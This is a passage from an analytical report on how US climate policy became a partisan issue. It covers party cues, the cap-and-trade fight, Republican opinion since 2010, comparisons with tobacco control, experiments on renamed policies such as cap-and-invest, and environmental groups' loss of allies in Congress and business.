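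Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became sceptical partly because prominent Democrats kept telling the public to worry. On this account, Republican voters who heard Gore or Obama demand action learned where the opposing party stood and moved away from it. Merkley and Stecula used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. They compared these measures with an automated count of the messages in news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. The researchers also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

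This result can be reconciled with the earlier finding by Brulle and colleagues that statements from Democrats raised average concern, since the average can rise if the statements alarm Democrats more than they repel Republicans. The harder problem is that Democrats talk most about climate change when a bill or treaty is pending, which is also when industry and Republican leaders attack it. A time series can't easily separate influences that rise and fall together. The experiment can, but its participants were paid online workers, who are not a cross-section of the electorate, and their reaction to a single message may not last. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, the campaigner George Marshall replied to the two researchers that attitudes also grow out of people's experience and worldview, which group identity then amplifies. That is probably true,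 but worldviews change slowly, and Republican opinion on climate moved a long way in a few years.

Tesler (2017), *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, offers the clearest evidence of party leaders' influence because it compares climate change with evolution. Scientists have reached a consensus on both, and conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both. If that doubt came only from religion or distrust of science, following the news should affect both about equally. Tesler found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives had been more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also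 the only country studied where greater interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

Tesler's survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. If so, the defeat or conversion of Republican moderates in 2010 also affected voters' opinions, by removing the politicians best placed to change them. A Democrat making an abstract case for climate science would be less persuasive and, by Merkley and Stecula's reasoning, could increase scepticism.

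Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, dates the decisive choices much earlier. He argues that environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with Gore and other congressional Democrats in the 1980s without seriously trying to find a Republican of similar standing. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and it found allies among conservative think tanks. Most of those think tanks still had no public position on climate change in the first half of the 1990s, so environmentalists might have won some of them over. The energy tax and Kyoto, which Heninger considers badly designed, then gave Republicans something to campaign against.

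Heninger supports this largely by elimination, arguing that environmental policy divides the parties much less in France and South Korea and that Republican ideology was much the same in 1985 as in 2005, so the decisions of particular people are the most likely cause. But a carbon limit threatened a large American industry based mostly in Republican-leaning states, and once serious proposals appeared, that industry had good reason to look for a party to defend it. An alliance with a prominent Republican might not have survived that pressure. The comparison with other countries has also become weaker. Heninger cites the British Conservatives as a right-wing party that continued to support environmentalism, but in October 2025 their leader promised to repeal the country's Climate Change Act.

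These accounts attribute very different shares of the partisan divide to cap-and-trade. If Heninger is right, earlier choices had divided the parties before 2000, well before the 2009 campaign. Skocpol's evidence suggests that the bill played a larger role, but a late one, since think tanks and Fox had already helped divide the parties by 2008. The Tea Party would have formed without a climate bill, though the bill gave it a target. Merkley and Stecula's theory implies that any prominent Democratic campaign would have done similar damage, so the bill's share depends on how much of the Democrats' messaging it prompted. The theory also implies that a movement could suffer this damage again each time its Democratic allies return to the subject.

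The roll-call scores put a rough limit on how much of the partisan gap in Congress the bill could have caused. The gap grew by 60 points between 1980 and 2010, and 50 of those points had appeared by 2000. We can't make a similar calculation for voters, because we don't know how their opinions would have developed without the bill. General polarization doesn't explain the whole divide, since the parties moved apart more sharply on the environment between 1987 and 2012 than on any other set of issues the Pew Research Center tracked. Cap-and-trade probably caused a modest part of the divide among voters and a much larger part of the silence among Republican politicians who had once favoured action.

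### The divide since 2010

The share of Americans who worry a great deal about climate change fell to 25 percent in 2011 but recovered to 45 percent in 2017, and had passed its 2007 level by then. It was 44 percent in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Concern did not recover among Republicans. In 2026 only 6 percent of them worried a great deal, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded for them.

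In March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the federal government was doing too little about climate change (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). The gap has been at least 51 points in every survey since Pew first asked the question in 2018. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately, so the figures in the table are best compared within each question.

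| Question | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Worry "a great deal" (Gallup) | 2009–2016 average | 49% | 15% | 34 points |
| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 points |
| Government does too little on climate (Kennedy and Pula) | 2018 | 89% | 35% | 54 points |
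| | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

The partisan gap can widen without the movement losing support. On Gallup's question about worry, the gap grew by 24 points after 2016, but 20 of those points came from rising worry among Democrats. Only the four-point fall among Republicans could count as harm. The 2009–2016 average includes the cap-and-trade fight and its aftermath, however, so it may not show an earlier fall. Gallup's question about causes goes back further, and a 24-point drop among Republicans since 2001 accounts for more than half of the change in that gap.

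Republican opinion on the causes of warming has since been stable. In Pew's surveys, 20 percent of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity in 2016 and 21 percent did in 2026. The cap-and-trade fight may have contributed to that low level, but a decade of polling shows no sign of any such effect fading, so we can't estimate its half-life. Guber suggests this is because climate change used to be a "hard" issue, on which people thought they needed technical knowledge, and has become an "easy" one, to which they react by habit and party loyalty. New evidence about the climate has little effect on such reactions.

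The hostility extends beyond climate policy. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 91 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans said that the government does too little to protect the environment, according to *Gallup poll*, a UPI news report. Asked a different question in 1990, more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending on the environment. Republicans still distinguish between environmental problems. In 2026, 38 percent of them worried a great deal about drinking water pollution, more than six times the share who worried as much about climate change. Pew also found that 54 percent of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change.

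Younger Republicans are the best reason to expect the partisan divide on climate to narrow somewhat. Among Republicans under 30, 48 percent say the government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. If younger Republicans keep their views, the party's overall figure will rise as they replace older members, but that would take decades. They may also become more like older Republicans as they age. Pew has found similar age differences for years, and so far these have not raised the overall Republican figure.

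### Gains and losses from one party's support

AI Impacts thinks environmentalists lost more from one party's turn against them than they gained from any greater commitment by the other. As the parties separated, public support stayed flat or fell, and fewer major environmental laws passed. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 American presidents signed four that it never ratified. Executive policy also began to change with each president. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush abandoned it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

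The decline in legislation has other possible causes. By 1990 Congress had already passed the basic laws on air, water and waste, and passing almost any law later became harder. The movement had also turned to a problem that was more expensive to solve. Even if the two parties had stayed on good terms, they might not have passed an economy-wide limit on carbon.

*US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin 2023) makes the best argument for the exchange. Democrats were divided over the climate bill in 2009, and Senate leaders worked as hard to persuade doubters in their own party as to persuade Republicans. Over the next decade the party lost seats in areas that depend on fossil fuels and gained them among educated professionals, while advocacy groups turned from persuading undecided legislators to mobilizing concerned voters. By 2022 climate policy had become such a priority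 for the party that every Democratic senator supported the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy and electric cars, mainly through tax credits. Even Joe Manchin of coal-dependent West Virginia voted for it, after winning large concessions. The act passed the Senate 51–50 with no Republican support, under budget rules that prevent a filibuster.

Egan and Mullin called the 2022 act the most consequential federal climate law to date. In July 2025 the Senate passed a Republican budget law, also by 51–50, that ended the credits for electric cars within months and phased out those for wind and solar power. The Trump administration then weakened fuel economy standards and limits on power plant emissions. Much of the largest gain from Democratic unity therefore lasted less than three years. Some of the act survived, such as credits for nuclear power and batteries, and so did the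 wind farms and factories that companies had already finished.

Economic interests did not protect the law as well as its supporters hoped. Egan and Mullin noted that four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38 percent of the country's operating clean-power capacity, and expected firms and workers there to press Republicans for support. Enough Republicans still voted to cut the credits for the cuts to pass. As of 2026, partisanship seems to have hurt climate policy more than it helped. It helped Democrats pass a climate law after they had failed to do so in 2010, but it left that law vulnerable to the next change of government.

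### Tobacco control after 1998

In 1998, tobacco control seemed likely to become a matter of partisan identity too, because the Senate vote that killed that year's tobacco bill followed party lines fairly closely. Forty-three Democrats and 14 Republicans voted to end debate, while 40 Republicans and two Democrats voted against.

The partisan division over tobacco did not last. In July 2004 the Senate voted 78–15 to let the FDA regulate tobacco, in a package that also paid tobacco growers to give up their production quotas. The payments no doubt attracted some of the votes, and House and Senate negotiators later removed the FDA provision. In 2009, however, more Republican senators voted for FDA regulation than against it. About 70 House Republicans supported the same law, and two weeks later eight voted for the climate bill.

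Ten years later Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. The measure was part of a large spending bill that Trump signed in December 2019, so its sponsorship is better evidence of what legislators thought about tobacco than the final vote is. McConnell, a senator from the tobacco state of Kentucky and by then majority leader, had introduced a bill to raise the age with Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia. The large tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul supported a higher age when both were under pressure over teenage vaping. Republicans could therefore vote for it without opposing the whole industry.

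Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, in families of both parties, and doctors could usually identify the cause. Climate change harms people less directly, and many of its worst effects lie in the future. This difference must have made tobacco control easier to support, but visible harm alone does not prevent a party divide. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and the parties still fought bitterly over masks and vaccines.

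Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies forced the release of millions of pages of their internal files in 1998. The files showed that executives had known nicotine was addictive and had studied how to attract teenagers. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Few politicians of either party wanted to be seen defending the companies. Journalists published comparable documents about Exxon's early climate research in 2015, long after Republicans had taken sides on climate policy. The Republican chairman of the House science committee responded by subpoenaing the state prosecutors who were investigating Exxon.

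Tobacco campaigners also won outside Washington. Cities and states banned smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and 19 states had raised the purchase age to 21 before Congress did. These laws let Republicans see that a restriction was popular and workable before they had to vote on it nationally. Egan and Mullin describe a similar wave of state climate laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, often passed with Republican support, but several Republican-led states later rolled theirs back. State laws seem to have helped only while the national parties allowed their members to disagree.

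That makes the difference in party cues the most plausible explanation, though leading Democrats did speak out against tobacco. Clinton campaigned against teenage smoking in 1996, and Gore told that year's Democratic convention about his sister's death from lung cancer. A simple version of Merkley and Stecula's theory, in which criticism from leading Democrats is enough to turn Republicans against a cause, predicts that tobacco control would have become a lasting party issue. But Republican voters also heard from McCain, who sponsored the 1998 bill, and from Republican attorneys general who had sued the companies, while some Democrats from tobacco states defended the growers. Philip Morris later broke with its rivals and backed FDA regulation.

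In 1998, a quarter of the Republican senators who voted supported advancing the tobacco bill, and the party had no settled position to enforce afterward. By the time cap-and-trade reached the Senate, Republicans and Democrats had been moving apart on the environment for almost two decades. Two cases are too few to prove that it mattered whether the parties had already divided before the fight, but this explanation fits both cases better than the amount of money spent or the bitterness of the fight.

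## Stigmatized vocabulary

After a campaign loses a policy fight, the words it used may put people off. Replacing a word is much easier than changing a party's position, but it only helps if people object to the word itself. Some people would dislike the policy under any name. Others infer the speaker's party from the word and react to that.

Researchers can tell these reactions apart by changing a proposal's name but not its content, then comparing opposition. If 50 percent of people oppose it under the old name and 30 percent under a new one, the old name accounts for 20 points of the opposition. If opposition stays at 50 percent under the new name, people dislike the policy itself. If opposition falls in only one party, the old name may signal allegiance to the other party, or members of that party may care more about something the name brings to mind, such as a tax. Changing the speaker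 helps separate those two explanations, because a word that signals allegiance to the Democrats should repel Republicans much less when a Republican uses it.

This substitution test can produce a different result once opponents have had time to respond. Nobody attacks the new name during a survey experiment, but in politics opponents may start attacking it within days.

### The renaming of cap-and-trade

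The phrase "cap and trade" had little appeal even before the political fight stigmatized it. In late March 2009, three months before the House vote, the Mellman Group tested 19 phrases on 800 likely voters in a poll for environmentalists. "Clean energy jobs" did best, with 42 percent very enthusiastic, while "cap and trade" came next to last with 7 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Buzzwords*. Democratic strategists told the newspaper that ordinary voters did not understand the phrase and that "trade" reminded them of the stock market. Obama had mostly stopped saying "cap and trade" by May. The poll compared a benefit with a method, so we can't tell from it how voters would have received the same bill under another name.

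Republicans renamed cap-and-trade "cap-and-tax". Paul Broun, a Georgia congressman, attacked the "cap-and-tax boondoggle" in a speech printed in the Congressional Record. Few listeners knew what the "cap" was in either name. Many Republicans moved on to "light switch tax" or "national energy tax", as the reporter Jim Tankersley explained on WNYC Studios' *Cleaning Up the Language*. All these names drew attention to the policy's cost, which its supporters could not remove by renaming the bill.

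Senate Democrats tried renaming cap-and-trade anyway. John Kerry and Barbara Boxer called the cap in their bill a "Global Warming Pollution Reduction and Investment program". In early 2010 Lindsey Graham declared cap-and-trade dead while drafting a bill with Kerry and Joe Lieberman that still capped large emitters and let them trade permits, according to Mother Jones' *Cap and Trade is Dead. Long Live Cap and Trade!* (2010). This was close to a real-world substitution test, and the hostility continued under the new names. In the end no Republican senator supported any version. The test wasn't clean, because the new proposal was narrower than the House bill and Republicans had spent months attacking the policy under its old name.

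The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, quoted in Mother Jones, argued that cap-and-trade became toxic because it was the leading proposal. In his view, opponents of any climate action attacked whatever was closest to passing and would have done the same to a different policy. Pielke (2010) rejected this explanation and noted that cap-and-trade was also losing ground in Japan and Australia. But it was the leading proposal in Australia too, so its decline there is consistent with Stavins's account. A writer for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, thought Republicans had begun to abandon cap-and-trade once Democrats embraced it. If either Stavins or the institute's writer was right, a better name would not have saved the bill.

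That autumn, Stavins (2010) warned in *Beware Scorched-Earth Strategies* that the "demonizing of cap-and-trade" could do longer-lasting harm by tainting market-based environmental policy in general. When Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022, they relied on subsidies rather than a carbon price. This fits his warning, although subsidies are easier to sell than a carbon price in any year.

### "Cap-and-invest" in the states

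The most successful new name was "cap-and-invest", used in Washington State after voters there had twice rejected a carbon tax. *The inside story of how 'cap and trade' became 'cap and invest'* (Mulkern, 2024) reports that Reuven Carlyle, then a Democratic state senator, takes credit for giving the alternative that name in 2019. But Edward Markey had introduced a bill in June 2008 that proposed what his office called a "Cap-and-Invest system", so the name was available to the federal campaign a year before the House vote.

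Washington State enacted its cap-and-invest law in 2021 and opened the market in 2023. The governors of New York and Pennsylvania then proposed programs under the same name. In Pennsylvania, the Republican leader of the state Senate called the plan "cap and tax", the attack Republicans in Congress had used fifteen years earlier.

California kept the old name for much longer. It launched its market as cap-and-trade in 2012 and renewed it in 2017, and the state's air regulator told Mulkern in 2024 that it had no plans to change the name. The legislature changed it a year later in AB 1207, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 19 September 2025, according to *California extends cap-and-trade to 2045, renames program "Cap-and-Invest"*, a notice from ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets. The law also changed the policy, for instance by concentrating the credits that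 households receive from permit sales in months when their bills are high, as the California Senate Committee on Environmental Quality's *AB 1207* (2025) explains. A phrase that U.S. senators avoided had done no obvious damage for more than a decade in a state that Democrats controlled.

In 2024 Washington's voters decided whether to repeal their program, in a measure whose official wording used several rival names. The measure concerned "carbon tax credit trading", would prohibit "cap and trade" or "cap and tax" programs, and would repeal "cap and invest", according to the Washington State Legislature's *Summary of Initiative 2117* (2024). About 62 percent voted to keep the program despite the hostile names on the ballot, though voters may have paid more attention to the campaigns than to the ballot's wording.

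Carattini, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Experiencing Carbon Pricing*, compared votes by neighbourhood and found that experience of the state's cap-and-invest program had raised support in areas of every political leaning. In their survey, support for cap-and-invest rose, while support for carbon pricing in general did not change. The new name might have helped. But the program also raised $1.8 billion for the state in its first year, and voters may have come to like what the money paid for. The study did not test the same program under a different name, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

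### Experiments on labels

Survey experiments come closer to holding the content fixed. In an American experiment published in 2010, 245 people recruited online chose between a cheaper product and an identical one whose price included a charge for carbon emissions, such as a $345 flight from New York to Los Angeles and the same flight for $352. Some participants saw the charge called a "carbon tax" and others a "carbon offset". The sentence explaining the charge's purpose also differed between the two groups, so a repeat experiment, in which 337 people chose between airline tickets, changed only the word. The table gives the share who chose the more expensive option.

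| Party | First study, "offset" | First study, "tax" | Second study, "offset" | Second study, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

The parties barely differed when the charge was called an "offset". Calling it a "tax" cut the Republican share by 40 points in the first study and 32 in the second. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only about 60 Republicans took part in the first study. Participants also didn't have to pay for the tickets they chose. The wording made less difference when the researchers asked whether the charge should be compulsory, which is closer to the choice voters face.

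The researchers asked participants to write down their thoughts as they decided. Republicans who read "tax" tended to start with reasons for buying the cheaper ticket, while those who read "offset" tended to start with reasons for buying the more expensive one. People usually think of more reasons for whichever option they consider first. In a third study, the researchers told 316 participants which ticket to argue for first. Among those who followed the instruction, the parties still differed over the tax when people listed their reasons in the order that came naturally to them. The difference disappeared when Republicans who read "tax" had to begin with the case for the more expensive ticket and everyone else with the case for the cheaper one. But fewer than half of those Republicans did so, and they may have been less hostile to the tax in the first place.

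Republicans disliked the word "tax" long before 2009, so these results do not measure damage from the climate fight, but they help explain why opponents wanted that word in the bill's name. They do not prove that "tax" works as a party marker, because the researchers never varied who was speaking.

A follow-up, *A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter* (Hardisty, Beall and colleagues, 2019), varied both the label and who was charged, fossil fuel companies or consumers. People preferred an offset charged to the companies over a tax charged to consumers. In a larger European experiment, *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective* (Funke, Konc and colleagues, 2026), 13,665 people in seven countries read a short description of either a carbon tax or emissions trading, the usual European name for cap-and-trade. Opposition was 27 percent for the tax and about 8 points lower for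 emissions trading, but support was nearly the same, at 36 percent for the tax and a point less for trading. The lower opposition to trading was mostly matched by more people who were neutral or said they didn't know.

Confusion probably caused part of that shift. The description of emissions trading was 30 percent longer because it had to explain the cap and the permits, so the descriptions differed in more than the label. The effect also varied by country. In Italy, support was 7 points higher for emissions trading than for a tax, but in Germany it was 14 points lower. Funke and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the difference in opposition arose because people thought emissions trading would cost less. They also cite conflicting earlier results. In one study, people were willing to pay as much under "cap-and-trade" as under "carbon tax", while in another, a carbon tax won more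 support when it was called a "climate contribution".

Americans' expectations about cost also affect which kinds of policy they prefer. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, asked a nationally representative sample to compare policies with the same environmental effect. Respondents liked standards best. Sixteen years after the Senate abandoned the climate bill, they preferred cap-and-trade and taxes on producers to taxes on consumers. Their answers reflected how they expected each policy to affect their electricity bills.

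A campaign can also lose supporters by tailoring its wording to a particular audience. In a Swedish experiment, Engstrom et al. (2026) found that matching wording to voters' ideology did not raise support for climate policy. A left-green framing lowered support among left-leaning voters compared with neutral wording, while right-leaning voters hardly reacted to any framing.

### New names for genetically modified food

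Opponents of GM food gave the term much of its bad reputation, which left the governments and companies that wanted to use the technology with a stigmatized name for it.

In the United States, the 2016 disclosure law replaced "genetically modified" with "bioengineered". England passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023, and the EU's new regulation refers to "new genomic techniques". None of these changes isolates the effect of a new name, because each term has its own legal definition. "Bioengineered" food must contain modified genetic material that conventional breeding could not have produced. England's "precision bred" plants and animals have only changes that could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. Someone who accepts a precision-bred tomato but refuses GM soya may object to genes from other species rather than to the name. Opponents have also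 applied the old term to the new techniques. GMWatch, for example, calls the EU regulation "new GMO rules".

A stigmatized term became more visible in Vermont in July 2016, when the state began requiring packages to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a close variant. Many manufacturers kept the labels after the federal law overrode the requirement. Food companies had long argued that such a label would read as a warning. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) used 7,871 survey responses on a five-point scale to compare attitudes in Vermont and the rest of the country, from three surveys before the labels appeared and two afterwards. They concluded that the labels reduced opposition in Vermont by 19 percent relative to the national trend.

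That figure comes from a model that estimates a fall of 0.59 points and allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. The simple comparison gives 0.28 points, or about 7 percent of Vermont's earlier average. The two groups also answered different questions: Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard. This difference doesn't matter if answers to both questions would have moved in parallel without the labels, but nobody can be sure they would have.

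The individual surveys make a lasting fall in opposition look doubtful. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014 and 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels. It dropped to 3.47 that November but rose to 3.72 by March 2017. The national average was the same in March 2017 as in March 2014. Much of the estimated effect therefore depends on a high reading just before the labels and a low one just after. Vermonters were also no more likely than before to say they had looked for or noticed information about genetic engineering.

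The study provides good evidence that plain labels did not increase opposition, and some evidence that opposition fell for a while when labels displayed the old words. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control. Lusk also told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that people who see the label on a brand they trust may decide that the ingredients are acceptable.

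### From nuclear magnetic resonance to MRI

Changing a name has sometimes completely removed an unwanted association. Chemists and physicists use the term nuclear magnetic resonance because the technique detects signals from atomic nuclei. A medical scanner uses a magnet and radio waves to make hydrogen nuclei in the patient's body give off signals, which a computer turns into an image. The scan involves no radioactivity or X-rays. Radiologists dropped "nuclear" in the early 1980s, as hospitals began buying the machines, and settled on magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI.

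The accident at Three Mile Island had happened only a few years earlier, and doctors worried that the word "nuclear" would frighten patients. Radiologists also had a professional reason for the change, since hospitals already had departments of nuclear medicine, which do use radioactive substances. It is hard to know how many patients the old name would have put off. But the scanners worked the same way under the new name, and public fear of nuclear technology did not extend to them.

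The fear would have rested on a misunderstanding, and no organized group had a reason to revive it. Patients also benefited directly from the scans. Climate campaigners were in a much worse position, because a carbon cap does raise the price of fossil fuels, and the companies that sell them had the money to remind voters of that whatever the policy was called.

### The costs of a new name

People who learn that a campaign has changed its language for tactical reasons may conclude that it is hiding something. In spring 2009 someone accidentally emailed journalists a summary of advice from ecoAmerica, an environmental marketing group. It recommended replacing "global warming" with "our deteriorating atmosphere" and "cap and trade" with terms such as "pollution reduction refund". The conservative Capital Research Center responded with *Greens Planning to Lie More Effectively About Global Warming*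 (2009). *Marketing climate change policies* (2009), on the environmental law scholars' blog Legal Planet, asked whether this was any better than the work of Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant whom environmentalists had condemned for similar advice. The critics had a point, because "pollution reduction refund" promises voters money and leaves out the limit on emissions.

Some supporters of carbon pricing also object to softer names for it. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-trade post-mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) dismissed "put a price on carbon" as a "fuzzy euphemism". Brian Heywood, the Republican donor behind the repeal measure in Washington State, told Mulkern that calling the program cap-and-invest was "putting lipstick on a pig". Carlyle could reply that the name was accurate. The state does invest the money, and companies covered by the cap bought more than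 91 percent of the permits at a May 2024 auction, so outside traders played a small part.

Campaigners who keep changing their words can also lose a shared name for the problem. In June 2009 a Democratic polling firm and the think tank Third Way, drawing on a dozen focus groups, advised Democrats to drop "cap and trade" and not to lead with global warming. Scientific American's *How to Sell Cap & Trade* reports that they also advised against "green jobs", which made some voters think of people making environmentally friendly soap. Other consultants kept recommending "green jobs" after the cap-and-trade bill failed. An environmental leader who had worked on the bill complained to Skocpol in 2012, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it."

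There was some reason to think that "global warming" had become a partisan term. Robert Perkowitz, the head of ecoAmerica, told the Los Angeles Times that 90 percent of people who heard the phrase thought first of Al Gore, and that it put off anyone who disliked him. Perkowitz was promoting an alternative at the time, and a new phrase would also have become associated with Gore if he had used it. Skocpol reports that advice to avoid the subject declined during the record heat of summer 2012, and that the New York media openly linked Hurricane Sandy to global warming that autumn. The pressure to avoid the words had eased within about three years, but Republican opposition to climate policy remained.

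## Lost access to officials and allies

Access is the ability to get a hearing from people who can change a decision. Legislators, agencies, companies and fellow campaigners can all withdraw it. Some disagree with the proposal. Some agree with it but fear that voters, party leaders or the courts will punish them for helping, and some no longer trust the campaigners. Campaigners can answer an objection by changing the proposal, and supporters who feared punishment may help again once the risk passes. Lost trust may last longer, because people who feel cheated may refuse to hear the next proposal, whatever it contains.

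Partisan identity may explain much of the access that climate campaigners lost after 2009. If Republicans refused to work with environmental groups because their party had turned against climate policy, counting those refusals separately would count the same damage twice. Lost access is a separate harm if officials or allies withdraw for reasons unrelated to party, or stay away after party pressure eases. Tobacco campaigners also lost access, but without a lasting party divide, so their experience helps separate the effects of partisanship from other causes of lost access.

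### McCain and Graham

In early February 2009, John McCain and Joe Lieberman were close to unveiling their fourth joint climate bill. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that McCain dropped out because he faced the first tough primary of his Senate career. J. D. Hayworth, a radio host and former congressman, had said he might run against McCain, according to Ryan Lizza's article in The New Yorker, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Tea Party and John McCain killed Planet Earth*. McCain had promised to cap carbon emissions in a presidential campaign that ended only three months earlier, so fear of punishment in the primary explains his retreat better than a change of mind.

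But McCain began to retreat about four months before the House passed its climate bill, so the backlash to that vote can't have caused his withdrawal, though it may help explain why he stayed away. Republican hostility to cap-and-trade was already strong enough to worry him, and he was the party's most recent presidential nominee. McCain beat Hayworth comfortably in August 2010 and remained in the Senate until his death in 2018, but he never sponsored another carbon cap.

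Lindsey Graham had several reasons for leaving. He withdrew on 24 April 2010, two days before he, Kerry and Lieberman planned to release their draft. EESI (2010), a policy institute in Washington, reported the withdrawal as temporary. In an open letter, Graham objected to Harry Reid's plan to take up immigration before the climate bill. He said this broke commitments that Democratic leaders had made to the three senators weeks earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Graham balked; can Dems win by losing on climate AND immigration?*

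Lizza's sources also described a fear of conservative media. One participant recalled that Graham hoped to get the bill as far along as possible before Fox News realized the talks were serious, according to Charleston City Paper's *Graham's climate chatter* (2010). That April, Fox's website ran a story saying the White House opposed higher petrol taxes that Graham had floated. Graham felt betrayed, and an aide remembered him "screaming profanities", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The New Yorker Details Collapse of Climate Bill*.

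Graham wrote his letter at the time, but he was leaving a controversial bill and had good reason to blame the other party. The more colourful stories come from the memories of people whose bill had just failed. Both sources suggest that Graham distrusted Democratic leaders, but not that he distrusted environmental groups. The groups lost their only Republican negotiator partly because of a dispute over the Senate's timetable, which was not a backlash against their campaign.

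Both senators still sided with them on at least one later issue. In May 2017 McCain, Graham and Susan Collins joined the Democrats to defeat, by 51–49, a resolution that would have repealed limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. Keeping an existing rule was a much smaller request than capping the whole economy's emissions, but McCain and Graham were willing to help with it seven years after abandoning the climate bill.

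### Committees and companies

Climate campaigners lost two allied committee chairmen when Republicans won the House in the 2010 election. Environmental groups had trusted Henry Waxman so much that they accepted concessions to industry they would probably have refused from another chairman, an Environmental Defense Fund official told Bartosiewicz and Miley. Fred Upton took over Waxman's committee in January 2011. Republicans closed the select committee on global warming that Edward Markey had led. Democrats created a similar committee when they regained the House in 2019, and Republicans closed it in 2023.

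USCAP, the alliance between environmental groups and large companies, had begun to break up before the election. On the day of the House vote, Caterpillar withdrew its support for the bill because of provisions affecting manufacturers. ConocoPhillips also came out against the bill, complaining that oil refiners would receive too few permits. Both companies and BP America left USCAP in February 2010. Michael Parr of DuPont, which stayed, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the members were by then lobbying separately. The bill had become so complicated that DuPont could no longer tell how much it would cost them.

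The companies had joined to shape a law they thought was coming, so they had less reason to stay once they disliked its terms and doubted it would pass. Party pressure may also have contributed. Skocpol writes that many politicians now had career reasons to avoid environmentalists and their business allies, which would have made the alliance less useful to a company.

Environmental groups may have lost less than they expected when the companies left. They had recruited companies largely to win over Republicans. Greg Dotson, a Democratic congressional aide at the time, recalled in Reilly and Bogardus (2016), *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves*, that the bill's supporters won a lot of business backing but little Republican support. Some corporate support had also returned by 2019, though Republican support had not. That year, nine years after BP left USCAP, the former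 members BP, Shell, Dow and DuPont were among thirteen companies that started the CEO Climate Dialogue, a new campaign for a federal carbon price, with four environmental groups that had also belonged to USCAP. Congress did not adopt a carbon price.

Environmental groups also clashed with possible allies over the design of the bill. In December 2009 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced a 39-page alternative that would have auctioned every permit and returned an average of $1,100 a year to a family of four. The large environmental groups saw it as a distraction. The head of one smaller group recalled Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, warning her in 2008 that supporting this approach would be a disaster. Congressional aides told the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley that the large groups had missed a chance to engage several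 undecided senators. These recollections date from after the bill's defeat. The foundation that commissioned Bartosiewicz and Miley had supported the rival approach, though it gave them full editorial freedom.

Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff during the fight, made the most direct complaint about the campaigners. In April 2011 he told a private meeting of donors that environmental groups had promised the president five Republican votes and delivered none. Emanuel had never treated the bill as a priority, so he had reason to blame someone else. He had also left the White House six months earlier, so his distrust could no longer limit the groups' access to it.

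Skocpol relied heavily on *The Climate War*, a book by the journalist Eric Pooley, because so many participants had a defeat to explain. Pooley interviewed USCAP's leaders during the campaign and finished writing before they knew they had lost. He also admired them and later took a senior job at the Environmental Defense Fund.

### The EPA and the states

Climate campaigners could still reach the Environmental Protection Agency while Congress was closed to them. In 2015 the agency issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon dioxide from power plants. Markey told Reilly and Bogardus that the coalitions built for the 2009 bill "were still there" when the administration developed the plan. Markey had an interest in saying so, since it made his failed bill look worthwhile, but Joe Goffman's career supports his claim. Goffman had helped draft the acid rain scheme while at the Environmental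 Defense Fund. He was frustrated at being excluded from talks on the climate bill, and in October 2009 he left the staff of the Senate environment committee for a senior post at the EPA, where he worked on the Clean Power Plan. He left the agency after Donald Trump took office and returned under Joe Biden to run its air office.

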